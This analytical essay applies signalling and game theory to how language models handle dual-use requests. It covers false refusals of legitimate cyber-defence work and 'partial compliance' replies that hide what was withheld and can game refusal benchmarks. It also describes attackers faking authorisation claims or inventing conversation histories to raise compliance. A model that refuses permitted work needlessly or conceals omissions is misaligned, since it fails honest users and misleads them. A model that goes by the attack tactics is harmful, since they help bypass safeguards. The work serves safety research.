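*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines cheap talk as communication that is free to send, binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs, and whose truth nobody can enforce. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values of this information into ranges and reveals only which range contains the true value.

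Sometimes there is only one range, so the message reveals nothing. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Cheap Talk* explains that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which messages are uninformative. If the receiver ignores what the sender says, the sender has no reason to say anything informative. Some games have only this kind of equilibrium, such as when the sender wants the same action from the receiver whatever the truth is. People who send a dual-use request are in that position, since honest users and attackers both want the model to answer.

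### Why attackers make the claim too

Let a₁ be the probability that the model answers a request that includes the claim, and a₀ the probability that it answers the same request without it. An attacker gains g > 0 from an answer and loses nothing by making the claim. His expected payoff is ga₁ with the claim and ga₀ without it, so every attacker makes the claim if a₁ is greater than a₀.

Suppose that a₁ is greater than a₀ in equilibrium. If some honest users leave the claim out, everyone who leaves it out is honest, because all the attackers make it. The developer's best response is to answer all of those users, so a₀ must be 1, which contradicts the assumption that a₁ is greater. Everyone must therefore make the claim. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which honest users and attackers send the same signal. The share of attackers among those who make the claim is p, just as it is among all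 users, so the developer learns nothing from the claim and falls back on the break-even rule.

The same argument applies if leaving the claim out improves the chance of an answer, because attackers can leave it out too. If a₁ equals a₀, the developer ignores the claim. So in every equilibrium, users are treated as if nobody could make claims. There is no separating equilibrium, in which honest users and attackers send different signals and only the honest users get answers, because attackers would switch to the honest users' signal.

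A claim can even count against the person who makes it. If every attacker makes the claim but only a share h of honest users do, the share of attackers among claimants is

p/(p + h(1 − p)).

This is greater than p whenever h is less than 1. A claim is evidence of honesty only if honest users make it more often than attackers do.

The invented example shows how quickly the claim can lose its value. Suppose that half of the 980 honest users happen to say they are authorised testers and none of the 20 attackers does. The developer can answer the 490 claimants and refuse everyone else, losing 490 instead of the 980 it would lose by refusing everyone.

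Attackers then learn of the claim and copy it. The claimants are now 490 honest users and 20 attackers, so the share of attackers is 3.9 per cent, well above the break-even share of about 1 per cent. Answering the claimants would provide 490 in value but do 2,000 in harm, so refusing them is better, and the total loss returns to 980.

At this point everyone who does not make the claim is honest, but answering only them would not work, because attackers can drop the claim as easily as they adopted it. If ten attackers make it and ten do not, attackers are 2 per cent of each group, and the developer should refuse both. Committing to a policy in advance does not help either, because an attacker uses whichever version of the request is more likely to be answered. Any policy that gives honest users some chance of an answer therefore gives attackers at least as good a chance.

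### Making false claims costly

The result changes if lying takes effort or risks a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) analyses cases between cheap talk, where lying does neither, and verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but cannot lie. An attacker who falsely claims authorisation might have to work to invent a consistent story, or might lose his account if the developer later finds him out.

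In the same example, suppose that all 980 honest users can make the claim freely, while an attacker must give up 30 per cent of what an answer is worth to him to make it falsely. If the model answered every claimant, all 20 attackers would lie and the loss would be 2,000. But the developer can commit to answering claimants just under 30 per cent of the time and refusing everyone else. An attacker would then give up slightly more by lying than he could expect to gain, so he does not lie. About 294 honest users get answers, and the loss is about 686 instead of 980. This works only if the developer keeps its commitment, and once no attacker makes the claim it will be tempted to answer every claimant. Without a commitment, there is an equilibrium in which the model answers 30 per cent of claimants and an average of 9.8 attackers lie. The answers that attackers get then add 294 in harm, which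 brings the loss back to 980.

The developer's loss falls in proportion to the burden of lying. If that burden equalled 60 per cent of the value of an answer, the loss would fall to about 392. If it exceeded the answer's full value, the developer could answer every claimant and lose nothing. At 30 per cent, though, the claim reduces the loss by less than the partial answer in the earlier illustration, which brought it down to 592 without asking anyone for a reason.

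Language models probably make lying easier, since they can write a plausible cover story in seconds. *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) models a sender who steers a language model to write a message, and a receiver who judges the message only by the linguistic features he notices. Zhu considers ways to help receivers notice more features and penalties for steering the model towards deception. In his numerical experiments, both measures reduced successful phishing, in which attackers trick people with fraudulent messages. Such a penalty would be harder to impose on an attacker who wrote his own cover story or used a model that the developer did not control.

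### Detecting false claims

A developer might instead try to detect lies. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds an imperfect lie detector to a cheap-talk game. The detector raises an alarm with probability β if the sender's message is false and with probability α if it is true. If β equals α, alarms don't depend on whether the message is true, and the game is ordinary cheap talk. If β is 1 and α is 0, the detector is perfect, and the game is effectively one in which the sender can't lie.

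The sender in their game has one of two types, and the receiver tries to guess which. Both types want him to guess wrong. The game has no separating equilibrium, because if the message revealed the type, the receiver would always guess correctly, and the sender would do better to send the opposite message. When one type is much more common than the other, the receiver ignores both the message and the alarm and guesses the common type. When the types are more evenly mixed, there is a partially separating equilibrium in which both types sometimes lie and the receiver uses the alarm.

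Pawlick and colleagues apply the game to honeypots, decoy computers that a network's owner sets up to attract intruders. The owner is the sender and can make a decoy look busy or a real system look idle. The intruder is the receiver and decides whether to attack. The intruder's detector catches 90 per cent of disguises and gives false alarms 30 per cent of the time. If fewer than 19 per cent of the systems are honeypots, he attacks all of them, even when the alarm sounds. When 28 per cent are honeypots, the owner disguises about half of them and 9 per cent of the real systems. The intruder then trusts appearances if there is no alarm and distrusts them about 83 per cent of the time if there is one.

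The mix of errors that a detector makes also affects how often people lie. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if β is greater than 1 − α, so that it catches many lies at the price of more false alarms, and conservative if β is less than 1 − α. When both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad for the receiver and the types are fairly evenly mixed, the share of truthful messages is

β/(α + β) with an aggressive detector, and
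(1 − β)/(2 − α − β) with a conservative one.

With an aggressive detector that flags 90 per cent of lies and 30 per cent of true messages, 75 per cent of messages are truthful. With a conservative one that flags 70 per cent of lies and 10 per cent of true messages, only 25 per cent are, even though the two rates are 60 points apart for both detectors. In numerical experiments, the receiver did best when the share of lies missed equalled the share of true messages flagged. The sender sometimes did better against a more accurate detector. An intruder with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, while one with a good detector sometimes withdraws.

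Refusal differs from this game because honest users want the developer to know who they are, and only attackers want to deceive it. In the example, all 1,000 users would therefore claim to be authorised, and the detector would try to pick out the 20 false claims. The table shows the result of refusing every user the detector flags, for three detectors each with a 60-point gap between β and α.

| False claims flagged | True claims flagged | False refusals | Leaks | Total loss |
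|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 98 | 6 | 698 |
| 80% | 20% | 196 | 4 | 596 |
| 90% | 30% | 294 | 2 | 494 |

The aggressive detector is best here, not the one with equal error rates. Each extra percentage point of attackers caught prevents 20 units of harm, while each extra point of honest users flagged loses only 9.8. Honest users also keep telling the truth whichever detector the developer chooses.

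A weak detector may be worth nothing. If it flagged 60 per cent of false claims and 30 per cent of true ones, the users it did not flag would include 686 honest people and eight attackers. Answering them would do harm of 800, more than the 686 they would gain, so the developer should refuse everyone and ignore the alarm. The detector is useful only if

(1 − β)pH < (1 − α)(1 − p)v,

which in this example means that unflagged claims must be less than 49 per cent as common among attackers as among honest users.

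A detector probably couldn't meet this condition for long by reading text. Pawlick and colleagues mention that fake product reviews tend to lack sensory and concrete detail, and that the mental effort of lying can give a speaker away. But an attacker who types a claim has time to prepare and can copy an honest engineer's message word for word. A detector that sees only the message must flag both copies at the same rate, so against this attacker β equals α and his claim is cheap talk again.

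### The minimum help that attackers can get

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (Wu et al., 2026) extends the problem from claims to everything attackers can imitate, including their history of interactions with the model. It separates the capability that a model releases in an answer from the evidence about how someone will use that capability. When attackers can copy that evidence and the model still gives useful answers, there is a minimum amount of help they can obtain in the worst case, which the paper derives exactly.

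A simple version, given here as an illustration, shows why there has to be one. Let x stand for everything the safeguard observes about a request, such as its wording, the stated purpose and the chat history. Let π(x) be the probability that the model answers when it observes x. If x varies among honest users according to a distribution D, the average honest user gets an answer with probability

q = E[π(x)], where x is drawn from D.

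An attacker who copies honest users at random draws x from the same distribution, so he also gets an answer with probability q. He may do better by copying the honest users whom the model answers most often, so his best chance is at least q under any rule the developer uses to turn evidence into decisions. If the developer answers 90 per cent of honest users, a perfect imitator can get an answer at least 90 per cent of the time.

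If all 20 attackers in the example are perfect imitators, the developer loses at least

980(1 − q) + 2,000q = 980 + 1,020q.

The loss is smallest when q is zero, so no policy based on evidence that attackers can copy does better than refusing everyone. If five of the 1,000 were attackers, answering everyone would be better, but all five would get help.

Wu and colleagues conclude that useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot coexist. In the simple case, a developer gives up usefulness by refusing everyone or safety by answering everyone. To keep both, the developer has to treat people differently based on something an attacker cannot easily copy, such as a credential issued outside the conversation, which restricts access. They show that a trusted credential can improve existing safeguards if it helps predict how people will use the answers, although removing the minimum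 entirely requires a stronger condition. They argue that the theory applies in practice, citing tests of dual-use requests, attacks that adapt to safeguards, and existing trusted-access programmes.

The trilemma depends on what counts as reliable. The result concerns the worst case, but real attackers may be careless or copy the wrong things. If a share s of the attackers imitate honest users perfectly and the safeguard stops the rest without false refusals, answering the remaining requests causes harm of 2,000 × s. That is better than refusing everyone if s is below 0.49. Such a safeguard could be well worth having, though it would not protect anyone from a capable attacker.

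In the illustration, the minimum also applies to the probability of getting a given answer, not to the harm the answer does, so a partial answer may still reduce that harm.

### How language models respond to claims and history

In the simple pooling model, a claim of authorisation should make no difference to the chance of an answer. In practice, such a claim seems to have made some language models more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal counts as false.

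The models refused 12.2 per cent of all requests. They refused 21.8 per cent of those that contained a sign of authorisation, such as a mention of the competition or of being on the defending team, and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers had a language model remove these signs from the requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. Stating a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. The second explanation fits the formula for the share of attackers among claimants. The published rates imply that only about 6 per cent of these honest requests included a sign of authorisation. In the example, if 6 per cent of honest users and all 20 attackers claimed to be authorised, about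 a quarter of the claimants would be attackers.

But if a policy is stricter with users who claim a purpose, attackers will learn to leave the claim out, and the extra refusals will fall on honest users who don't know that the claim hurts them. These users may include automated agents. Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions often state that it is authorized to do defensive work, and an agent may be unable to rephrase a request after a refusal.

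The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers detected refusals by searching for standard phrases, including warnings about misuse, so a model that answered with a warning could count as refusing. In a sample of 200 replies, this method labelled 50 per cent as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35 per cent. If models added more warnings when users mentioned authorisation, the method would exaggerate the effect of authorisation. The search for signs of authorisation was also rough, because it relied on words such as "defender", which is also part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus software.

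The rewriting experiment provides better evidence, because it compares similar requests with and without the claim. But Campbell and colleagues say they rephrased requests that the models had refused. A model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request would refuse less often on a second attempt even if the wording did not matter. They do not report results for resubmitting the original requests unchanged. They also found that models refused 50 per cent of requests that combined a sign of authorisation with words associated with attacks, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

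Wording associated with attacks had a larger effect than authorisation. The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained such words and 11.2 per cent of the others. They refused most often when asked to make systems more secure (43.8 per cent) or analyse malicious software (34.3 per cent), and never when asked to analyse logs. Campbell and colleagues recommend that models consider the user's intent instead, but an attacker can imitate whatever a model treats as a sign of good intent.

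Conversation history can also change a model's decision without providing reliable information about the user. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong et al., 2026) introduces 3R-Bench, a set of 150 real questions from a cybersecurity forum, divided equally between benign, ambiguous and high-risk requests. The researchers put these questions to eight more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They recorded a user's statement that a server was his own as a claim of authorisation, not as proof.

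The researchers first sent the 50 ambiguous requests without any history, and the models complied fully 75.3 per cent of the time. Compliance fell to 57.8 per cent when the same requests followed an invented exchange in which the model appeared to have refused the request twice. When the model appeared to have accepted twice, compliance was 81.0 per cent.

The models complied more often after an acceptance than after a refusal, even when the accepted request was on a different subject. In a smaller test with 20 requests, they complied 42 per cent of the time after invented refusals, 68 per cent after accepting an unrelated request, and 77 per cent after accepting the same one. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a smaller set, the gap between accepted and refused histories appeared again, but the increase over no history did not. Earlier refusals barely affected benign requests,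 and the models answered 397 of 400 in full.

These results illustrate how a policy can favour attackers when it depends on evidence they can copy. Suppose that half of the honest users send an ambiguous request without any history and the other half send it after two refusals. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured, about 67 per cent of these users would get a full answer. An attacker who could supply a false history of acceptance would get one 81 per cent of the time. An attacker who could not do so could still start a new conversation after a refusal and return to the 75 per cent rate for requests without a history.

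A longer conversation sometimes made the models less compliant. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues placed 75 requests, 25 of each kind, after a discussion that moved from an explanation of the task to a limited demonstration, and then asked for another version. Full compliance fell from 74.2 per cent without the earlier discussion to 57.2 per cent with it. Six of the eight models became more cautious, and two became less cautious. Among replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54 per cent referred to the earlier discussion, compared with 5 per cent of those that remained compliant.

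Full answers to benign requests also fell, from 199 to 180 out of 200, so better recognition of dangerous requests can explain at most part of the change. The context may have helped some models recognise what the requests could achieve together. Neither study measures how often real attackers make false claims or invent histories, which a developer would need to know to decide how much weight to give a user's claims or history.

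### When a claim still helps

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that talk is sometimes credible but does not generally lead to efficient outcomes. It can be informative when the speaker and listener want similar things. An honest user and a developer both want the model to give a suitable answer, so a statement of purpose can help the model choose one even if it is not a reliable guide to whether the model should answer at all. For example, someone repairing a server and someone writing a training course may ask the same question but need different answers.

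In a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the amount of detail users need is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The developer wants to give each user what he needs, but every user would like 0.1 more, and both sides consider too much detail as bad as too little by the same amount. Users cannot credibly state their exact needs, because they would all exaggerate, but they can credibly say whether their need is below or above 0.3. The AI then gives 0.15 to users in the lower range and 0.65 to those in the upper range, which are the midpoints of the two ranges. A user who needs 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so nobody gains by misreporting.

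If users want b more detail than they need, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b. The lower range shrinks as b grows and disappears at b = 0.25, where users can no longer say anything credible. An attacker who wants as much detail as possible, whatever he says he needs, is an extreme case of this conflict.

Fitting the answer to the stated purpose can also make lying less useful. An attacker who claims to be repairing a server may get advice on repairing servers, which is of little use to him. But lying may reduce the help he gets only slightly. In the example of the hostile coworker, a list of tactics to watch for gave the spiteful person much the same help as a list of tactics to use.

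Claims can also help assign responsibility. A false statement leaves a record that the user deceived the developer, which may justify closing the account or support a legal case. The record reduces harm only if the prospect of punishment deters attackers, as the 30 per cent penalty for lying did in the example. Attackers with anonymous accounts have little to fear.

A claim is more credible when it counts against the speaker than when it helps them. Honest users seldom have a reason to say that they intend to hurt someone, except in fiction or as a joke, so refusing people who say this turns away few honest users. The rule misses attackers who have learned to hide their intent, but it can be worthwhile as long as some have not.

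A claim of good purpose is still useful as long as enough attackers fail to make it. Suppose all 980 honest users in the example say that they are authorised, and the model answers only users who say so. Each attacker who lies causes a loss of 100, so this policy is better than refusing everyone, which loses 980, if at most nine of the 20 attackers lie. With four liars, the loss is 400. If only half of the honest users make the claim, the loss with four liars rises to 890, and with five liars it would be better to refuse everyone.

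If liars are more dangerous than other attackers, the developer must consider how much harm they would do as well as how many there are. Suppose the four who lie would each do harm of 300 and the other 16 would each do harm of 50, so that the average is still 100. Answering claimants would then cause harm of 1,200, and the developer should refuse everyone. The number of liars may also rise once the policy takes effect, because attackers who previously had no need to lie would now have a reason to.

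## Whether an answer can help honest users without helping attackers

A developer would not have to choose between false refusals and leakage if the model could write answers that only honest users could use. Mattsson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the question about a hostile coworker, warned that the person asking might be the hostile one, and asked for a reply that would help only a sincere person. The model answered that this was impossible, but that it could get close by writing from the target's side. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. This advice is little use to a bully, but it may also help the target less than the list of tactics in the earlier answer.

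The researchers analyse games in which an AI gives advice that both sides can read, to find out whether a better answer could avoid that loss.

### Why the defender's best strategy reveals the attacker's

These are zero-sum games between an attacker and a defender, who is the honest user. Both players know the payoffs and move simultaneously. Each player's best strategy is the minimax one, which is often random. The players may be unable to compute these strategies, but the AI can.

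In an invented example, a police force has one team to guard three roads. An attack on an unguarded road causes damage of 6 in the north, 3 in the south and 1 in the west, and an attack on a guarded road causes none. The police do best by guarding the north road two thirds of the time and the south road the other third. The expected damage from an attack is then 6 × 1/3 = 2 in the north, 3 × 2/3 = 2 in the south and 1 in the west.

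An attacker who learns these probabilities can easily work out his best strategy. He should ignore the west road, where he would do less damage, and divide his attacks between the other two so that the police gain nothing by favouring either. If he attacks the north road with probability q, he does expected damage of 3(1 − q) when the team is in the north and 6q when it is in the south. These are equal when q = 1/3.

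With three roads, the attacker could have found this answer on his own. Finding out which moves are worth using is much harder in a game with thousands of moves. If he knows the defender's best strategy, he can see which moves those are, and then he only has to solve a set of linear equations.

Lemma 1 of the paper makes this precise for generic games, a class that excludes certain coincidental ties but includes almost every zero-sum game. Finding the attacker's best strategy from the payoffs alone is P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. If the defender's best strategy is known, the problem belongs to DET, a class that includes solving linear equations of this kind. Many processors working in parallel can solve DET problems very quickly. Computer scientists conjecture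 that some problems in P can't be sped up this way, but nobody has proved it.

### The impossibility theorem

Theorem 2 assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and also every problem in DET. Under this assumption, an AI cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every generic game, the AI tells the defender enough to compute her best strategy.
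- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the AI does not tell the attacker enough to compute his.
- No situational awareness: the AI cannot tell who is asking, so both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof follows from Lemma 1. If the advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy, the attacker, who is at least as able, can compute it too and derive his own best strategy from it. Any two of the conditions are compatible if the attacker needs help to find his strategy. The AI could advise the defender in private, publish its advice, or say nothing.

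The harm in this theorem is limited. In the road example, if the police follow the advice, an attacker who reads it cannot do more than 2 in expected damage. He gains by not wasting an attack on the west road. He also has a strategy that does expected damage of at least 2 against any police force, including one that never saw the advice. The theorem is about what the attacker can compute, not how much damage he does. It also leaves open whether an AI could give the defender nearly complete help while giving the attacker very little.

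The gap between P and DET may not matter much in practice. Ordinary computers routinely solve large problems in P, including zero-sum games, so many attackers would not need the AI. Proposition 4 therefore uses a game that is harder to solve. The defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, L and R. The strengths add up to 2B, and the attacker sends a force of strength B against one target. The stronger side at that target wins 1 and the other loses 1. A coin toss settles a tie at L, while the defender wins a tie at R. The table gives the defender's average payoff.

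| Strength that the defender puts at L | Attack on L | Attack on R |
|---|---|---|
| More than B | 1 | −1 |
| Exactly B | 0 | 1 |
| Less than B | −1 | 1 |

If the defender can split her resources equally between the two targets, she should do so two thirds of the time and favour L the other third. The attacker should then attack L two thirds of the time. If she can't split them equally, she should favour each target half the time, and he should attack each target equally often.

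Resources of strength 3, 2 and 1 can be split into two groups of equal total strength, but 4, 1 and 1 cannot. Deciding whether a long list of numbers can be split this way is an NP-complete problem, which means no known method solves every case in polynomial time. But the defender's best strategy includes an equal split whenever one exists, so the attacker can also learn how to play from advice that describes this strategy.

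### Information that only one side can use

In the paper's other model, the players lack information rather than computing power. The AI knows the state of the world, while the players know only how likely each state is. Both players trust what the AI tells them.

In one game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a defender and an attacker each search one of them. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and they get 1/2 each if they both find it or both miss it. Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it. The attacker still guesses correctly half the time, and then they share it, so she averages (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they share the treasure every time and she is back to 1/2, and no other public advice can help her either.

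Proposition 6 shows that public advice can sometimes help only the defender. The defender chooses top or bottom, the attacker chooses left or right, and there are four equally likely states. The table gives the defender's payoff, and the attacker gets 1 minus that amount.

| State | Top, left | Top, right | Bottom, left | Bottom, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
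| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Without advice, the defender's payoff averages 1/2 whatever the players do. In states A and B, only her choice matters, so she gets 1 if she knows the state. In C and D, only the attacker's choice matters, so she gets 0 if he knows the state. An AI that always reveals the state therefore leaves her average at 1/2.

If the AI instead reveals the state only when it is A or B, and sends the same message in C and D, the defender gets 1 in A and B. In C and D, the players don't know which of the two states they are in, so she averages 1/2. Her overall average is 3/4, the most she could get with private advice. The attacker also learns when the state is A or B, but he can't use this information.

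An answer to a dual-use request can follow the same rule if it is possible to separate what helps honest users from what helps attackers. The advice to keep notes and talk to a manager resembles states A and B. But separating what helps each group may be difficult. Mattsson and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi that finding the best public disclosure for a defender is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games.

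### When help makes the honest user worse off

An AI that tries to help the defender can leave her worse off, because the attacker changes his behaviour when he expects her to get help. Proposition 7 shows this with a non-zero-sum game that has two equally likely states. The defender can guess which state is true or decline to guess. Each cell gives her payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
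|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines to guess. The attacker then plays R, and the defender gets 3. If an AI can tell her the state in private, the attacker expects her to guess correctly and plays L, so she gets only 2. Once he has played L, she still does better with the information than without it, so the AI has no reason to withhold it.

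Proposition 8 is a similar result for public advice. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack that leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI can prove that a strong defender is strong, which deters the attacker and raises the defender's payoff to 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff is −3.5 with the AI and 2 without it.

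Both losses depend on the assumption that the AI cannot commit to silence. A refusal policy is such a commitment, so a developer could avoid these losses by training a model never to answer certain questions, provided the policy held even when an answer would clearly help the person asking. Commitment does not help with Theorem 2 or the treasure game, where the problem is that both players get the same advice.

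### Where the assumptions fail

The zero-sum assumption fits the coworker example, in which the honest user is the attacker's target. But many people who send dual-use requests have no such opponent. For example, a chemist who asks about a dangerous reaction is not competing with a terrorist who asks the same question. Withholding the location from both players in the treasure game leaves the defender no worse off, because she gets 1/2 either way, but a chemist who is refused loses the whole value of the answer.

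Theorem 2's assumption that the attacker is at least as able as the defender can also be false, which helps the developer. The owner of a server can read its logs and install updates, so advice to do these things is more useful to her than to an outsider. The theorem also would not apply if the AI could encrypt its advice so that only the defender could read it.

Mattsson and colleagues also consider giving up one of the three conditions. To gain some situational awareness, the AI could ask follow-up questions that a real target could answer more easily than an attacker, such as what the coworker said and how it felt. It could also measure how long the user takes to reply. But an attacker can invent experiences, and will do so if the advice is worth the effort.

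The AI could instead give imperfect advice, such as a strategy that is close to the best one. The researchers expect commercial pressure to work against this, because developers train models to satisfy users. They add that deliberately limiting answers could amount to manipulating users. They also suggest attackers may value information they can act on quickly, while defenders may want protection against many kinds of attack. If so, leaving out immediately usable details would hurt attackers more than defenders.

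### Safe completions

OpenAI has trained models to leave out such details. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains that the company trained its earlier model o3 either to comply or to refuse. The model fully answered a question about setting off fireworks from a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. GPT-5 withheld the technical values when asked the question that o3 had answered. It referred the user to safety standards, licensed professionals and the manufacturer's data, which a professional can probably obtain more easily than an attacker.

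During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a full answer to a dual-use request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a limited answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the limited answer. If the full answer scored 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.7, and the model would learn to give the full answer instead. The penalty for a leak therefore depends on how much a minor violation lowers the safety score. The share of attackers does not affect the reward, because the scores depend only on the prompt and the reply.

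OpenAI compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The first pair differed only in safety training, while the second, o3 and GPT-5, also differed in many other ways. Safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer in the first pair, and GPT-5's rate of safe replies to these prompts was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

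The evidence on usefulness is less clear. An automated grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe replies. In the controlled pair, the average rose by more than one point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing bare refusals of apparently malicious requests with safety advice and alternatives. Some of these requests may have come from honest users, because OpenAI's classifier tended to label doubtful prompts as malicious.

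Averaging value over safe replies alone can also hide a loss to honest users. Suppose an old model gives full but unsafe answers to 60 per cent of dual-use prompts and safe replies to the other 40 per cent. To an honest user, each full answer is worth 4 and each safe reply 2.5. A new model gives safe replies worth 2.8 to all the prompts. The average for safe replies rises from 2.5 to 2.8, but the average value to honest users across all replies falls from 3.4 to 2.8.

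OpenAI's human reviewers avoided this problem by comparing the helpfulness of replies whether or not they were safe. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the safe-completion model in the controlled pair more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal-trained model 30 per cent. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. Training a model to give limited answers, rather than only to comply or refuse, thus seems to have made its replies more useful without making them less safe. But these figures combine benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, so they do not show how much honest users gained on dual-use requests.

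### Vague answers and safer tasks

Users prefer a limited answer to an outright refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine putting questions to a chatbot for honest or malicious reasons, and then to rate eight prewritten replies each. Some replies used "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable details and does not mention that anything is missing. This lowered ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants rated full answers highest, whichever motive they imagined.

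These ratings don't show that the replies were useful. For example, when a user asked for some classic jokes, the partial reply said that humour had been part of human culture for centuries and often involved wordplay, but included no jokes. A benchmark that counts only explicit refusals would record this as an answer, so a developer could lower its measured rate of false refusals by giving vague, unhelpful replies. The user may also not realise that the model withheld something, and so may not look for it elsewhere.

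*Let Them Down Easy!* cannot show whether partial compliance reduces leakage, because its questions were mild, such as how vaccines work. The researchers also made sure that none of the replies contained harmful content.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *OpenSafeIntent*. Their benchmark contains 115 tasks, each with benign, dual-use and malicious versions, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. They gave the prompts to 20 models and sorted the replies to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they offered. The models almost never refused outright.

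| Reply to a dual-use prompt | Share that the grader judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer to the original question | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 52% |

Leaving out step-by-step instructions did not reliably make an answer safe. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a general answer can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. In line with this, the models were less consistently safe when asked for explanations or troubleshooting than when asked for a plan or procedure.

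The models chose which kind of reply to give, so the table does not prove that reframing a task makes an answer safer. They may have reframed tasks that were easy to make safe and given general answers on the most dangerous topics. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the human raters differed from one another by 0.56.

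Wording affected safety too. For 25 per cent of the tasks, the average model gave safe replies to some of the five dual-use wordings and unsafe replies to others. For another 21 per cent, every reply was unsafe. An attacker who knew which wording to use could therefore get an unsafe reply on almost half of the tasks.

Some of these failures occurred even though the model could recognise the danger. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of reply would be appropriate. GPT-5.4, which has had safe-completion training, often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

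### How much usefulness honest users lose

In the invented example, giving everyone a partial answer led to a loss of 592, compared with 980 for refusing everyone. That calculation assumed that a partial answer did only a tenth of the harm of a full one, which may have been too optimistic, judging by the benchmark's figures. Suppose an unsafe partial answer does the full harm of 100 and a safe one does none. If 58 per cent of partial answers are unsafe, the 20 attackers do expected harm of 20 × 58 = 1,160. Honest users lose another 392 because partial answers are less useful to them. The total loss is 1,552, so the developer would do better to refuse everyone.

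If only 19 per cent are unsafe, as with the reframed tasks, the harm falls to 380 and the total loss to 772. The partial answer is then better than refusal, provided it is worth at least 0.39 to an honest user. These calculations probably overstate the harm, because OpenAI found that the unsafe replies of models with safe-completion training tended to be less severe.

A safe answer to a dual-use request may be almost as helpful as a safe answer to a benign one. When a model in the *OpenSafeIntent* tests replied safely to both the benign and the dual-use version of a task, the reply to the dual-use version scored only 0.04 lower for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Uppaal and colleagues advise caution about small differences in these scores. The comparison also leaves out tasks for which the model did not give a safe answer, and honest users might lose the most help on those tasks.

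Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, found a much larger loss. They took 398 queries that look harmful and gave each one an innocent purpose. For each query, they listed information that would serve that purpose and used language models to remove anything that could help someone do harm, which left about 18 pieces. The 14 models they tested supplied between 10.5 and 37.6 per cent of this information in their first replies. When the query included its purpose, the models supplied between about 25 and 72 per cent.

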